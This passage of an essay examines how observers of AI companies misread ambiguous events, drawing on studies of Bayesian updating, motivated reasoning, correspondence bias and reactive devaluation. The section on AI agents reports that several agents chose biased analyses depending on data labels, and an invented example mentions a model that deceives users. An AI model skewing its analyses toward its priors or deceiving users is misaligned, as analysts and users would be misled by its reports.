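### How much misreading it takes

Rabin and Schrag had modeled the problem earlier without explaining what causes it. In their model, every signal has a definite meaning, but a person unknowingly misreads a fixed share of the signals that contradict their current belief. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that their own two-state model is mathematically the same, with unclear signals in place of misread ones.

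Suppose that signals are right 75 percent of the time, and that a person starts with no opinion but misreads half of the signals that contradict whatever they currently believe. Even with unlimited evidence, that person has about a 13 percent chance of ending up certain of the wrong answer. If signals are right only 60 percent of the time, the chance is 34 percent. People always reach the truth eventually if they misread few enough contrary signals, which means fewer than one in three when signals are 75 percent accurate.

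In an experiment reported in *How much do we learn*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that participants misread 19 percent of the signals that contradicted their priors. Participants also acted as if they had missed 28 percent of all signals. By Rabin and Schrag's formula, a person who misreads contrary signals at that 19 percent rate can remain wrong permanently only if each signal is right less than about 62 percent of the time. So the bias does little lasting harm where evidence is strong. News about AI companies may often be less reliable than that, and people probably misread an unexplained departure more easily than a signal in a laboratory task.

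In the model, people who have held the same view throughout are usually overconfident, but recent converts tend to be underconfident, because they used to misread evidence for the view they now hold. By this reasoning, outsiders learn more from a longtime defender who turns against a company than from someone who never trusted it and makes the same criticism.

### Using one claim to judge both the source and the facts

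Double updating can also happen when a person learns about a source and its subject at the same time. In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) call this mistake "pre-screening". A person first uses what an expert says to judge the expert's credibility, then uses that revised judgment to decide how much weight to give the same statement.

Suppose a former employee says that a company is reckless. Two listeners both think there is an even chance that the speaker is well informed, and so right 90 percent of the time, or merely guessing. One listener is already 80 percent sure that the company is reckless, and the other is 20 percent sure. If they use the statement once, they move to 90 and 37 percent, which brings them closer together. Pre-screeners use it twice, first to judge the speaker and then to judge the company. The listener who already agreed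 with the statement now sees a 60 percent chance that the speaker is well informed, while the one who disagreed sees a 34 percent chance. When they weigh the statement again with those figures, they move to 92 and 30 percent, slightly further apart than they began. The numbers are invented, and the effect of one statement is small, but it can build up over many.

People can reasonably trust a speaker a little more for saying something they have grounds to believe. They make an error when they then use that extra trust as a reason to believe the same statement more strongly. Hsiaw and Cheng show that when people make this error, early impressions of a source can create lasting disagreement, and people who start with identical beliefs can reach different conclusions after hearing the same experts in a different order. They also argue that too little trust is hard to undo. Someone who already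 distrusts a company's safety team will learn little from its next report, even if the report is good.

People judge experts by whether they agree with them. The UCI School of Social Ecology described an experiment in which agreement with an expert's view on abortion affected trust more than twice as much as the expert's credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view as much as a medical doctor whose view they didn't know. This suggests that a listener could easily mistake agreement for competence, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone used the same information twice.

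### Can it be rational to drift in a direction one can predict?

People who follow Bayes' rule cannot expect, on average, to become more confident of something than they are now, because an event can raise a belief only if its absence would lower it. If they did expect this, they should already be more confident. Yet people can often predict how their opinions will shift. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of a student leaving for a liberal university who has no firm view on gun control but can guess which view they will come to hold. Someone who takes a job at an AI company, or joins a group of its critics, could similarly guess how their views will change.

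Dorst argues that such a drift can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, in the special sense that it leaves a rational person unsure how to respond to it. In the main example, a word search, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P?A?ET can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determines whether she gets a string with a solution. If she finds "planet", she knows the answer. If she finds nothing, there may be no word, or she may have missed it.

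Dorst supposes that the searcher finds the word in half the cases where there is one. When there is no word, her confidence should fall from 50 percent to 33. When there is a word and she misses it, the string still looks somewhat word-like, so Dorst thinks her confidence should rise to 67 percent, though she can't be sure she is responding correctly. Her average confidence after the search is ½ × 33 + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 67, or about 58 percent, a rise she could predict before she started. Each search is also likely to make her more accurate, but after many of them she will be confident that more than half the strings had solutions.

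Arguments can work in the same way. People look harder for flaws in a study that surprises them, and MIT News quotes Dorst as calling this sensible. If they find a flaw, they have clear evidence against the study, but if they don't, they are left unsure whether it has one. So a critic who searches a company's safety reports for evasions and a supporter who searches the critic's articles for mistakes could each move predictably further toward their own side without intending to be unfair. Dorst tested the word-search effect online with 250 people and reports that the results supported it, though the experiment can't show that people are right to shift their views this way.

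The LessWrong post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes the second point. It argues that Haley needs prior beliefs about everything she might observe, including whether a string will *seem* word-like to her. Once she has those, each observation determines exactly how much she should change her beliefs, and the predictable rise disappears. It attributes any remaining ambiguity to incomplete prior beliefs or to errors in working out what follows from them.

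A commenter on the post turned the objection into a bet. Suppose heads gives Haley a solvable string, and she expects her confidence in heads to average 52 percent after the search. A gambler buys a ticket from her now, for 50 cents, that pays a dollar on heads. The gambler also agrees to buy a second ticket from her after the search, for 48 cents, that pays a dollar on tails. One of the tickets must pay, so the gambler spends 98 cents and collects a dollar, and Haley loses two cents. She can avoid the loss by refusing to fix the second price in advance, but it is hard to see why she would refuse if she expects the ticket to be worth 48 cents to her. Dorst maintains that updates of this kind never commit a person to a sure loss.

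The disagreement is about whether reason can require Haley to respond to a feature she cannot reliably detect. In Dorst's example, 67 percent is the right level of confidence only when there is a word. If Haley could tell that 67 percent was right, she could infer that there was a word and become certain. The example therefore depends on her doubting her own judgment. Dorst thinks such doubt is ordinary and rational, but according to the post, it is a failure to say what she has observed.

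The post is more convincing as practical advice. After failed searches, Dorst's Haley is on average 44 percent confident that there was a word, but there was one in only a third of those cases. If she checked her results, she would learn to lower her estimates. The post also accepts that something like Dorst's mechanism may explain how people actually polarize.

Even if Dorst is right, the argument doesn't justify double updating. Each of Haley's searches gives her some information, but an ambiguous signal in the model of Fryer and colleagues gives none. An observer who becomes more confident after seeing one is counting their existing opinion as new evidence.

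### One year, written down twice

In a hypothetical example, two people follow an AI company for a year. One begins 60 percent confident that the company is careful about safety, and the other 40 percent. Each writes a short note after every event and later consults only the notes.

| Month | What happened | Trusting observer's note | Distrustful observer's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A safety researcher resigns and gives no reason | Normal turnover at a healthy company | Another one has seen enough |
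| March | The company delays a model by six weeks for more testing | Put caution before revenue | Found something bad and is hiding it |
| May | An outside auditor confirms that the company ran every test it had promised | Kept its word | Kept its word this time |
| July | The company publishes a longer safety policy with fewer numerical limits | A more thorough policy | A weaker policy |
| September | The auditor finds that the company skipped a promised test | Broke its word once | Broke its word |
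| November | The head of safety moves to another senior job at the company | Safety people are gaining influence | They pushed out the head of safety |

Suppose the auditor's May report doubles the odds that the company is careful, the September report halves them, and the other four events are equally likely at a careful company and a careless one. Anyone working from the "What happened" column should then finish the year where they started, whether that was 60 or 40 percent.

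If the observers instead give each of their own notes as much weight as an auditor's report, the trusting one finishes at 96 percent and the distrustful one at 4 percent. In December, each can cite five of the six events as support for their view, and both cite four of the same events.

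## When observers read an event the way they want to

The two observers who kept notes on an AI company for a year reached very different views of it through bad bookkeeping, which could happen even if neither wanted the company to be careful or careless. Real observers often do have a preference. An employee with shares in the company hopes it is trustworthy, and a critic who has called it reckless for years would like to be proved right.

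Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to favor a conclusion one wants, beyond what one's prior justifies. The conclusion people want can be the opposite of the one they expect. People with a high prior on danger expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, but hardly any of them want one. If avoiding catastrophe were their only wish, motivated reasoning would lead them to favor reassuring interpretations. But people who have issued public warnings may also want to have been right, or to keep the respect of others who gave the same warnings, so knowing what observers fear is not enough to tell what they want to find.

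The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People sometimes want to reach an accurate conclusion and sometimes a particular one. Kunda argued that even in the second case they try to be reasonable, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a respectable justification for it. If so, people can easily read an ambiguous event the way they want to, because respectable justifications exist for several conclusions.

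### Why wanting and expecting look alike

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so each method supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better, and said afterwards that they were more convinced of their original view.

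Someone with no preferred answer could give the same quality ratings, even though they look like bias. People can reasonably rate a source more highly when it agrees with what they already have grounds to believe, as with the former employee who called a company reckless. The students' growing conviction is harder to justify, because two equally good studies with opposite results should cancel out. But double updating could also produce it without any wish, as could the kind of background belief that lets reasonable observers diverge.

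Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem affects the two most common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as in the death penalty experiment. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Either change affects how welcome the information is, but it also affects other things that influence reasoning, such as how plausible the information seems. If defenders of an AI company praise an audit that clears it but criticize an audit that uses the same methods and finds fault, they may be protecting the company, or they may think that an audit with a surprising result is more likely to be wrong.

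Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reach a similar conclusion about climate change research. Scientific messages often fail to persuade well-informed Republicans, perhaps because they want to reject the message or because they don't trust climate scientists. The evidence rarely distinguishes these two explanations, partly because people tend to trust sources that share their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that researchers had little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

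People who distrust a source may listen to better evidence or a more credible source, but people defending a conclusion they want will find fault with those too, unless something changes what they want. People who aim for accuracy can still be wrong. Druckman and McGrath cite research in which people of all political views became more inclined to believe in climate change on unusually warm days.

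### A message that should teach nothing

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem by giving people messages from which a good Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on politically charged topics. One question asked for the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2016, given that it was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. Participants gave their median, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

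Each participant then received a message stating that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

Suppose a participant guesses 50 and reads that the answer is greater. She thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50, so from her point of view True News and Fake News each had a one in two chance of sending that message. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she should trust the source as much as if it had said "less". This holds whatever her prior about crime under Obama, because the message compares the answer with the median of her own beliefs. For the same reason, neither message confirms her existing view more than the other, which removes the confirmation bias that leads to double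 updating.

Participants nevertheless thought that a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favored their party than when it favored the other one. Thaler found the effect on eight of the nine political topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, participants trusted messages less than those favoring their party but more than those favoring the other. A replication a year later gave the same main results.

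On the political topics, participants even trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. If someone's guess is too high, a message that the answer is higher still can only come from Fake News. Participants tended to err in the direction they found attractive, so the false messages were often the ones they wanted to hear.

The result could be misleading if people gave hasty first guesses and then thought of points in their party's favor on the next screen. Their guesses would then no longer have been their true medians when they judged the message. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on welcome messages, but couldn't completely rule out this possibility.

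The same design would work for any question about AI companies that has a checkable numerical answer. Participants could guess how many safety researchers left a company last year. A source of unknown honesty would then tell them that the true number was higher than their guess. Critics and defenders should trust that message equally if each guess was an honest median.

### Choosing a side before reading the evidence

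Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used another property of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect a person's final belief. Tripling the odds and then halving them gives the same result as halving and then tripling them. But if learning one fact makes a person want to read the next ones in a certain way, the order will matter.

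They first tested whether party loyalty has this effect. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real state ballot measures, such as a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could choose at random whether a participant saw Democrats supporting it and Republicans opposing it, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, before or after they saw the endorsements.

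Participants' support for a measure was about 12 points higher when their own party's politicians endorsed it than when the other party's did, more than twice the effect of reading a favorable argument rather than an unfavorable one. They also rated arguments that matched their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Participants seem to have treated the endorsement as information about the measure, which is reasonable for people who think their party usually supports good policies, though many earlier researchers would have called these results motivated reasoning. Seeing the endorsement before the argument, when it could have affected how they read it, did not increase the endorsement's effect. The estimated change was slightly negative, and the margin of error ruled out an increase of even one point.

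Little and Nunnari then replaced the endorsements with a task. They randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three measures, with a bonus for being more persuasive than an opponent. Everyone read four short pieces of information about each measure. Some learned their side before reading and others afterwards.

Writing an argument moved people toward their assigned side, whether they learned that side before or after reading. Among those who learned it after reading, participants who argued for a ballot measure were about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. The gap was nearly 12 points among those who knew their side from the start. Sides were assigned at random, so a person's side wasn't evidence about whether the measure was a good idea, and prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

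The beliefs of people who already knew their side drifted apart as they read, which accounted for roughly half of the extra gap. These people were also more likely to use information that helped their side in what they wrote. Both analyses were devised after the fact, and a planned test found no clear sign that people remembered such information better. The rest of the extra gap may have a simpler cause. People who knew their side early seem to have shifted toward it twice, once on hearing it and again while writing, while the others made both shifts at once.

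These results seem to conflict with Thaler's finding that party loyalty distorts judgment. One possible reason is the choice of topics. Thaler asked about crime, guns and immigration, on which the parties have long-standing positions, while Little and Nunnari needed measures that weren't associated with either party. They accept that people may behave differently on an issue such as abortion. Their test also couldn't detect whether wishes had shaped people's priors before the experiment began, which they think is nearly impossible to detect with any design.

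### What this suggests about public commentators

Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians, activists and others who spend much of their time arguing may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. The same could be true of people who argue about AI companies in public, including company spokespeople, professional critics and commentators known for one view. When a safety researcher resigns, these people usually know which side they will argue before they read the resignation letter, as the participants with the wider gap did.

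This extrapolates from ordinary people who wrote short arguments about ballot measures. The effect could be larger or smaller for commentators. They argue for years instead of minutes, but they mostly chose their side, often for good reasons, and some would suffer professionally for being wrong. They may also be unusually careful thinkers. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) measured people's beliefs before and after they received imperfect evidence on partisan questions. Participants who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the answer Bayes' rule gives, and there was little evidence that their ability made them more biased.

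So cleverness may help while having a side to defend hurts, and nobody has measured how the two combine in people who follow AI companies for a living. Even if commentators are more prone to distortion, that wouldn't show that any particular argument they make is wrong. In any case, an easy precaution is for writers to read the documents before deciding what the article will argue. Little and Nunnari also suggest that people practice arguing against their own beliefs, since people were pulled toward whichever side they were assigned.

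### When there are several stories to choose from

The six recurring explanations for events at AI companies may give people an extra way to read an event as they want to. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, studied how people interpret a signal that two different models could explain. Participants saw a colored ball drawn from one of two urns, X or Y, and estimated the chance that it came from X. They didn't know which of two carts the urn stood on, and the same color could be evidence for X on one cart and for Y on the other. In half of the tasks, participants earned more if the urn was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without making X more likely.

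More than 60 percent of participants behaved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, taking a weighted average of both possibilities. Hoping for X raised their estimates by only about half a point. Around 17 percent instead picked whichever cart best fitted the color they saw and ignored the other, and hoping for X raised their estimates by about 8 points. The size of this second group depends on the statistical assumptions. In another analysis it was about a third of the sample, but its members still responded more strongly than the others to what they hoped for.

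An invented example shows why picking one explanation is risky. Suppose a company's head of safety leaves. An observer would see an 80 percent chance that the company is careless if management forced the departure, and a 30 percent chance if it was a normal career move. Both explanations fit the facts equally well, so an observer who averages them gets 55 percent. If a slight preference for the company leads this observer to give the career move a 55 percent chance, the average falls only to 52.5 percent. But an observer with the same preference who adopts whichever explanation seems to fit better would end up at 30 percent, and a slight preference the other way would have led them to 80 percent.

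### Paying people to be right

Some apparent motivated reasoning may come from people giving survey answers that make their side look good without believing them. Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. The payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know.

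Paying people to be accurate does not remove the whole effect. Thaler's participants had a better chance of a $10 bonus if they judged messages accurately, but they still trusted welcome messages more. Thaler also asked half of them to guess again after reading the message. They were more likely to revise their guesses in their party's favor than against it, even though someone who only wanted to make a political statement could have done so with the first guess. In the arguing experiment, Little and Nunnari paid people for accurate estimates of how others would vote. Arguing affected those estimates about half as much as it affected people's own support.

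Someone who angrily posts that a resignation proves a cover-up may therefore be claiming more than they would bet on. Paying people for correct answers could reveal that gap only on questions that can eventually be settled, and the reasons for a resignation often stay private.

### Whether concern about AI divides by party

If party positions distort how people read the news about a topic, their effect on AI news depends on whether the parties have taken positions on AI. Until recently, Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on it. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

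Polls from 2026 show a political divide in concern about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. The liberal figure has since risen to 61 percent, while the conservative figure is almost unchanged at 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that Democrats' opinions have since become much less favorable and Republicans' more favorable.

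Democrats and Republicans are still not fully divided over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

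A party gap doesn't show that anyone is reasoning toward a conclusion they want. The Trump administration has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight, so a Democrat who thinks oversight prevents disasters has a straightforward reason to be more worried than before. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. But as AI becomes a party issue, it will look more like Thaler's topics and less like an obscure ballot measure. If the difference in topics explains the conflicting results, ordinary partisans may start to distort news about AI companies, even if they mostly haven't until now.

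### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured people's views on AI risk and then tested how they interpret an event at an AI company. The closest is the Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares, which recorded listeners' estimates of AI risk before and after a talk. Listeners who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that listeners were updating their beliefs. The same pattern would appear if listeners were swayed by a speaker they wanted to agree with. The poll also had no comparison group and did not ask listeners to interpret an event at a company.

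A study combining the designs above could settle the matter. Before seeing any event, participants would record their priors on danger and on sincerity, how likely they think various events are at a careful company and at a careless one, and which answer they would prefer. Everyone would then read the same file on a real but little-known event, with the company's name removed. The file might contain a resignation letter, the company's reply and its record of published safety tests. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to argue for the company or for the person who resigned, telling half of them their side before they read the file and half afterwards. At the end, all participants would estimate the chance that the company had been careless.

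If people rely only on their priors, the beliefs recorded at the start should predict the final estimates, and when participants learned their side should not matter. Those who learned it early should end up further apart if having a side distorts how people read evidence. To test the wishes participants already have, the researchers could add Thaler's questions about countable facts, such as how many of its promised tests the company published. Critics and defenders of AI companies should trust the "higher" and "lower" messages equally unless they want one of them to be true.

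Recruiting enough professional commentators would be the hard part. Little and Nunnari needed 1,500 people to estimate their 4.7-point order effect with a standard error of 1.3 points. With 150 people, the standard error would be about 4 points, too large to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. The study would therefore have to start with the general public, and could detect an effect among commentators only if it were much larger.

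### AI agents with priors of their own

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) ran a similar experiment on AI agents, which analysts now use to examine data and draw conclusions. Yang first measured which propositions each of four agents considered more likely. The agents then analyzed artificial datasets on medicine, elections and military conflict in a total of 1,800 runs. Yang kept the numbers the same but changed the labels. In the medical task, for example, the data contained a real harmful effect on cancer rates, which Yang labeled as an effect of alcohol in some runs and of COVID-19 vaccination in others.

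The agents' conclusions shifted toward what they already considered likely. Given identical data, three of the four consistently concluded that alcohol was harmful but usually did not conclude that vaccination was. The correct analysis left out measurements taken after the exposure, because including them hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis that included them in 6 percent of the alcohol runs and 66 percent of the vaccination runs.

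Yang considers the evidence for motivated reasoning only suggestive. The strongest evidence comes from a second dataset, in which there was no real harm but including the later measurements made it look as if there was. With this dataset, two agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, sometimes chose the faulty analysis for alcohol but never for vaccination. A fixed belief about how to analyze each substance would not produce that reversal between datasets.

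The bias varied with the model and the prompt. In the medical and military tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached almost the same yes-or-no conclusions whatever the label. For GLM-5.2, the gap between how often it found harm from alcohol and from vaccination fell from 88 percentage points to 54 when the prompt specified what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure.

None of the tasks concerned AI companies, but an analyst could use Yang's method when asking an agent whether safety researchers are leaving a company unusually fast. The analyst would give the agent the same staffing data twice, once with the company's name and once without it. If the answer changes, it depends partly on the agent's prior views of the company.

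## How outsiders assign motives to companies and their critics

Most arguments about AI companies are over motives. Hiding a company's name works when people assess staffing figures, but it is harder to do when they assess motives, because people judge a motive partly by who acted. Psychologists have studied several ways people infer intentions from actions. None of the experiments described here involved an AI company, but each has an obvious counterpart in how people talk about one.

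### Statements made under orders

Spokespeople defend decisions they may have opposed, and departing employees may praise a company because their contract forbids them to criticize it. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) tested how well people allow for such pressure. They gave 51 Duke University students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some were told that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the instructor had assigned it. All the students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

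| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The two numbers in the bottom row are 21 points apart, though they would be about equal if an assigned essay revealed nothing about its writer. The gap was 42 points when the writer had a choice, so participants did allow for the assignment, but doing so only halved the gap.

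Some participants may not have noticed the instructions. A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the opening statement for a college debate, in which speakers often argue for positions they reject. Participants clearly understood that these debaters had little choice, but the gap for assigned statements was still nearly 18 points. A third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation, gave a similar result. Psychologists now call this tendency correspondence bias. Carleton College's *Factors Possibly Contributing to Findings of Correspondence Bias* notes that researchers using the same method replicated it for over 30 years, mostly with American college students.

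Some of the gap may be reasonable, because the writers still had to come up with arguments, and people argue better for what they believe. Suppose 30 percent of students favor Castro. If told to defend him, all of them would write a convincing essay, and so would 60 percent of the other students. A convincing essay should then raise the chance that its writer favors Castro from 30 to 42 percent. Jones and Harris thought their participants had inferred more than a rational analysis would justify. They expected the effect to disappear if a speaker only read out someone else's text, which is close to what happens when a communications team drafts an executive's statement.

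Outsiders can learn more about someone's opinion when that person does less than the job required. Participants who read a debater's balanced statement about Castro rated the debater's attitude at 33 if the debater had been told to defend Castro, and at about 40 if the same statement came from a debater told to attack him. A spokesperson's halfhearted defense of a release may likewise reveal more about the spokesperson's opinion than an enthusiastic one.

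Participants' own opinions also seem to have mattered most when the evidence was hardest to interpret. When the writer had to defend Castro, which few students would have done by choice, estimates varied widely and tended to follow the participant's own opinion of Castro. The correlation was 0.50 among ten people in the first experiment and 0.93 among seven in the second. Such small groups provide only weak evidence, but the results fit the idea that people rely on their prior views when what someone says conflicts with the circumstances.

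### When a side effect looks deliberate

A company might release a model to make money, knowing this will also push its rivals to move faster. Whether people say it sped up the race on purpose may depend on whether they think a faster race is bad.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In the first, the chairman hears that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. He doesn't care about the environment, wants as much profit as possible and approves the program. Of the people who read this story, 82 percent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the program would help the environment, and only 23 percent of readers said that he helped it intentionally.

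The same effect appeared outside business in a second experiment, with 42 people. In the story, a lieutenant who cared only about taking a hill sent soldiers there, knowing that this would move them into the line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. The harm was called intentional by 77 percent of participants who read about it, and the help by 30 percent. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 points of blame for the harm, but only 1.4 points of praise for the help. Knobe suggested that this readiness to blame may explain why people call bad side effects intentional. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

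Knobe's participants read exactly what the chairman wanted, so they didn't have to guess his motive. Two observers could therefore agree about everything an executive was thinking and still disagree about whether the executive acted intentionally. An observer who already considers AI danger likely might say that the company deliberately fueled a dangerous race, while someone who expects faster AI to cure diseases sooner might describe the same decision as ordinary business with a fortunate side effect.

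This becomes a factual mistake when a third person hears "deliberately" and concludes that the company wanted the harm. To avoid it, one can ask whether the executive would still have made the decision if it had caused no harm, as Knobe's chairman would have. The narrower charge, that a company foresaw a harm and went ahead anyway, is serious enough, and it is easier to prove because internal documents may record the warnings.

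### Care on one side, hostility on the other

Opponents in a conflict also attribute the same kind of behavior to different motives. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports a study that asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why a party engages in conflict with the other one. On a seven-point scale, those asked about their own party rated love for its members at 4.5 and hatred of the other party at 3.6. Those asked about the opposing party rated love at 3.5 and hatred at 4.6.

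Surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians showed the same pattern, though Palestinians rated love only slightly above hatred as their own side's motive. In another survey, Israelis who more strongly attributed Palestinian violence to hatred were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was weak (0.23), and either attitude could have caused the other.

Waytz and colleagues then tried to change the pattern with money. They told 331 Democrats and Republicans that their answers would be compared with what the other party's members said about themselves, and offered some of them a chance of a $12 bonus for accuracy. Participants who weren't offered the bonus rated the opposing party's hatred at 5.3 and its love at 3.9. Those who were offered it rated love higher than hatred, at 4.7 to 4.4.

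This doesn't show that the paid group had come to think better of their opponents. Most people describe their own motives generously, so a participant could have tried to win the bonus by predicting opponents' flattering answers without believing them. The paid group was also more optimistic that the parties could resolve their disputes, which is some sign of a deeper change, but it was not significantly more willing to negotiate.

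In arguments about AI, company staff may believe they release models to help patients and programmers, and that their critics are hostile to technology. The critics may believe they are protecting the public from people who hold it in contempt. The comparison with the experiments is loose, since critics accuse AI companies of greed more often than of hatred. Still, the bonus task suggests that before settling on a motive, an observer can usefully write down how the other side would explain its action and ask someone on that side whether the account is fair. The observer doesn't have to believe this account, but can then compare how well each explanation fits the evidence.

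### A concession from the wrong side

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary offers it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a survey of American pedestrians that Ross ran in the 1980s with Constance Stillinger and others. The researchers described a plan for deep cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons, and varied whom they named as its author. Among pedestrians told that the plan came from US president Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it favored the United States or treated both sides equally. That compares with 80 percent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

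Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same tendency with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan less favorably when they thought it came from the Palestinians. People could also devalue proposals from an opposing faction in their own country. Jewish hawks thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not.

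Such suspicion can be sensible. The person who wrote a proposal usually understands it better than the person reading it, and an opponent who is eager to sign may have noticed a loophole. If an AI company suddenly accepts the outside audits that its critics have demanded for years, the critics have some reason to ask what the auditors won't be allowed to see. But it can also mislead, as it misled the Israelis who marked down their own government's plan.

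Critics can guard against this by publishing the terms they would accept before the company makes an offer. They might ask that auditors choose their own tests, see the unreleased model and publish without the company's approval. If the company meets these terms and the critics raise new objections, they should be able to point to something in the offer that they had not foreseen. Setting terms in advance would also help a company that dismisses a proposal because a hostile campaign group wrote it.

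### Reading a closed government

During the Cold War, Western officials had to infer what Soviet leaders wanted from speeches, troop numbers and diplomatic gestures. People who watch AI companies from outside are in a similar position, though the officials had spies and much more at stake. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti examined how John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, made these inferences.

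Holsti analyzed more than 400 documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He recorded each time Dulles judged how hostile, strong or successful the Soviet Union was, or how good or bad it was in general. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the country as weaker or failing, but his general opinion of it hardly changed. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles replied that he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

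On this view, threats showed that the Soviet leaders were hostile, and friendly gestures showed that they were hostile but weak. This reasoning may be only a small error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is peaceful, a 45 percent chance that it is hostile and strong, and a 45 percent chance that it is hostile and weak. Suppose also that the chance of a friendly gesture is 80 percent from a peaceful rival, 60 percent from a hostile and weak one, and 10 percent from a hostile and strong one. After seeing a friendly gesture, the official should raise the chance that the rival is hostile and weak from 45 to 68 percent, and so is right to think weakness the most likely explanation. But the chance that the rival is peaceful should also rise, from 10 to 20 percent. It should reach 28 percent after a second such gesture, so an official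 whose estimate never moves is ignoring some of the evidence.

Holsti did not measure what the Soviet leaders intended, so his study can't show how wrong Dulles was. Dulles may also have sounded more certain in public than he was, to keep Congress and America's allies united.

Critics may attribute a company's caution to weakness. If it delays a model, for example, they may say that it has fallen behind or run short of computing power. Sometimes that is true, and others can test the explanation. A company that was cautious only because it was weak should become less cautious once it has caught up. If it keeps delaying models for safety tests while it is in the lead, critics should give up the explanation.

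### One company, several plans

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see each other's behavior as more centralized, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents in their own government, but see only what a foreign government says and does. When a foreign government contradicts itself, they suspect deceit before confusion. Jervis also thought people harmed by another government's action are too quick to believe it was aimed at them.

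In an imaginary week at an AI company, the safety team publishes a paper on Monday showing that the newest model sometimes deceives its users. On Tuesday the sales team offers that model to hospitals at a discount. On Wednesday the company's lobbyists oppose a bill that would require safety tests, and on Thursday the board sets up a safety committee. The researchers may have been waiting months for permission to publish. The sales team may have had a quarterly target and never read the paper, and the board may have created the committee because some directors were angry about the lobbying. But an outsider might see a single plan to advertise the model's power with the paper, capture the market with the discount, and use the committee to argue that no law is needed.

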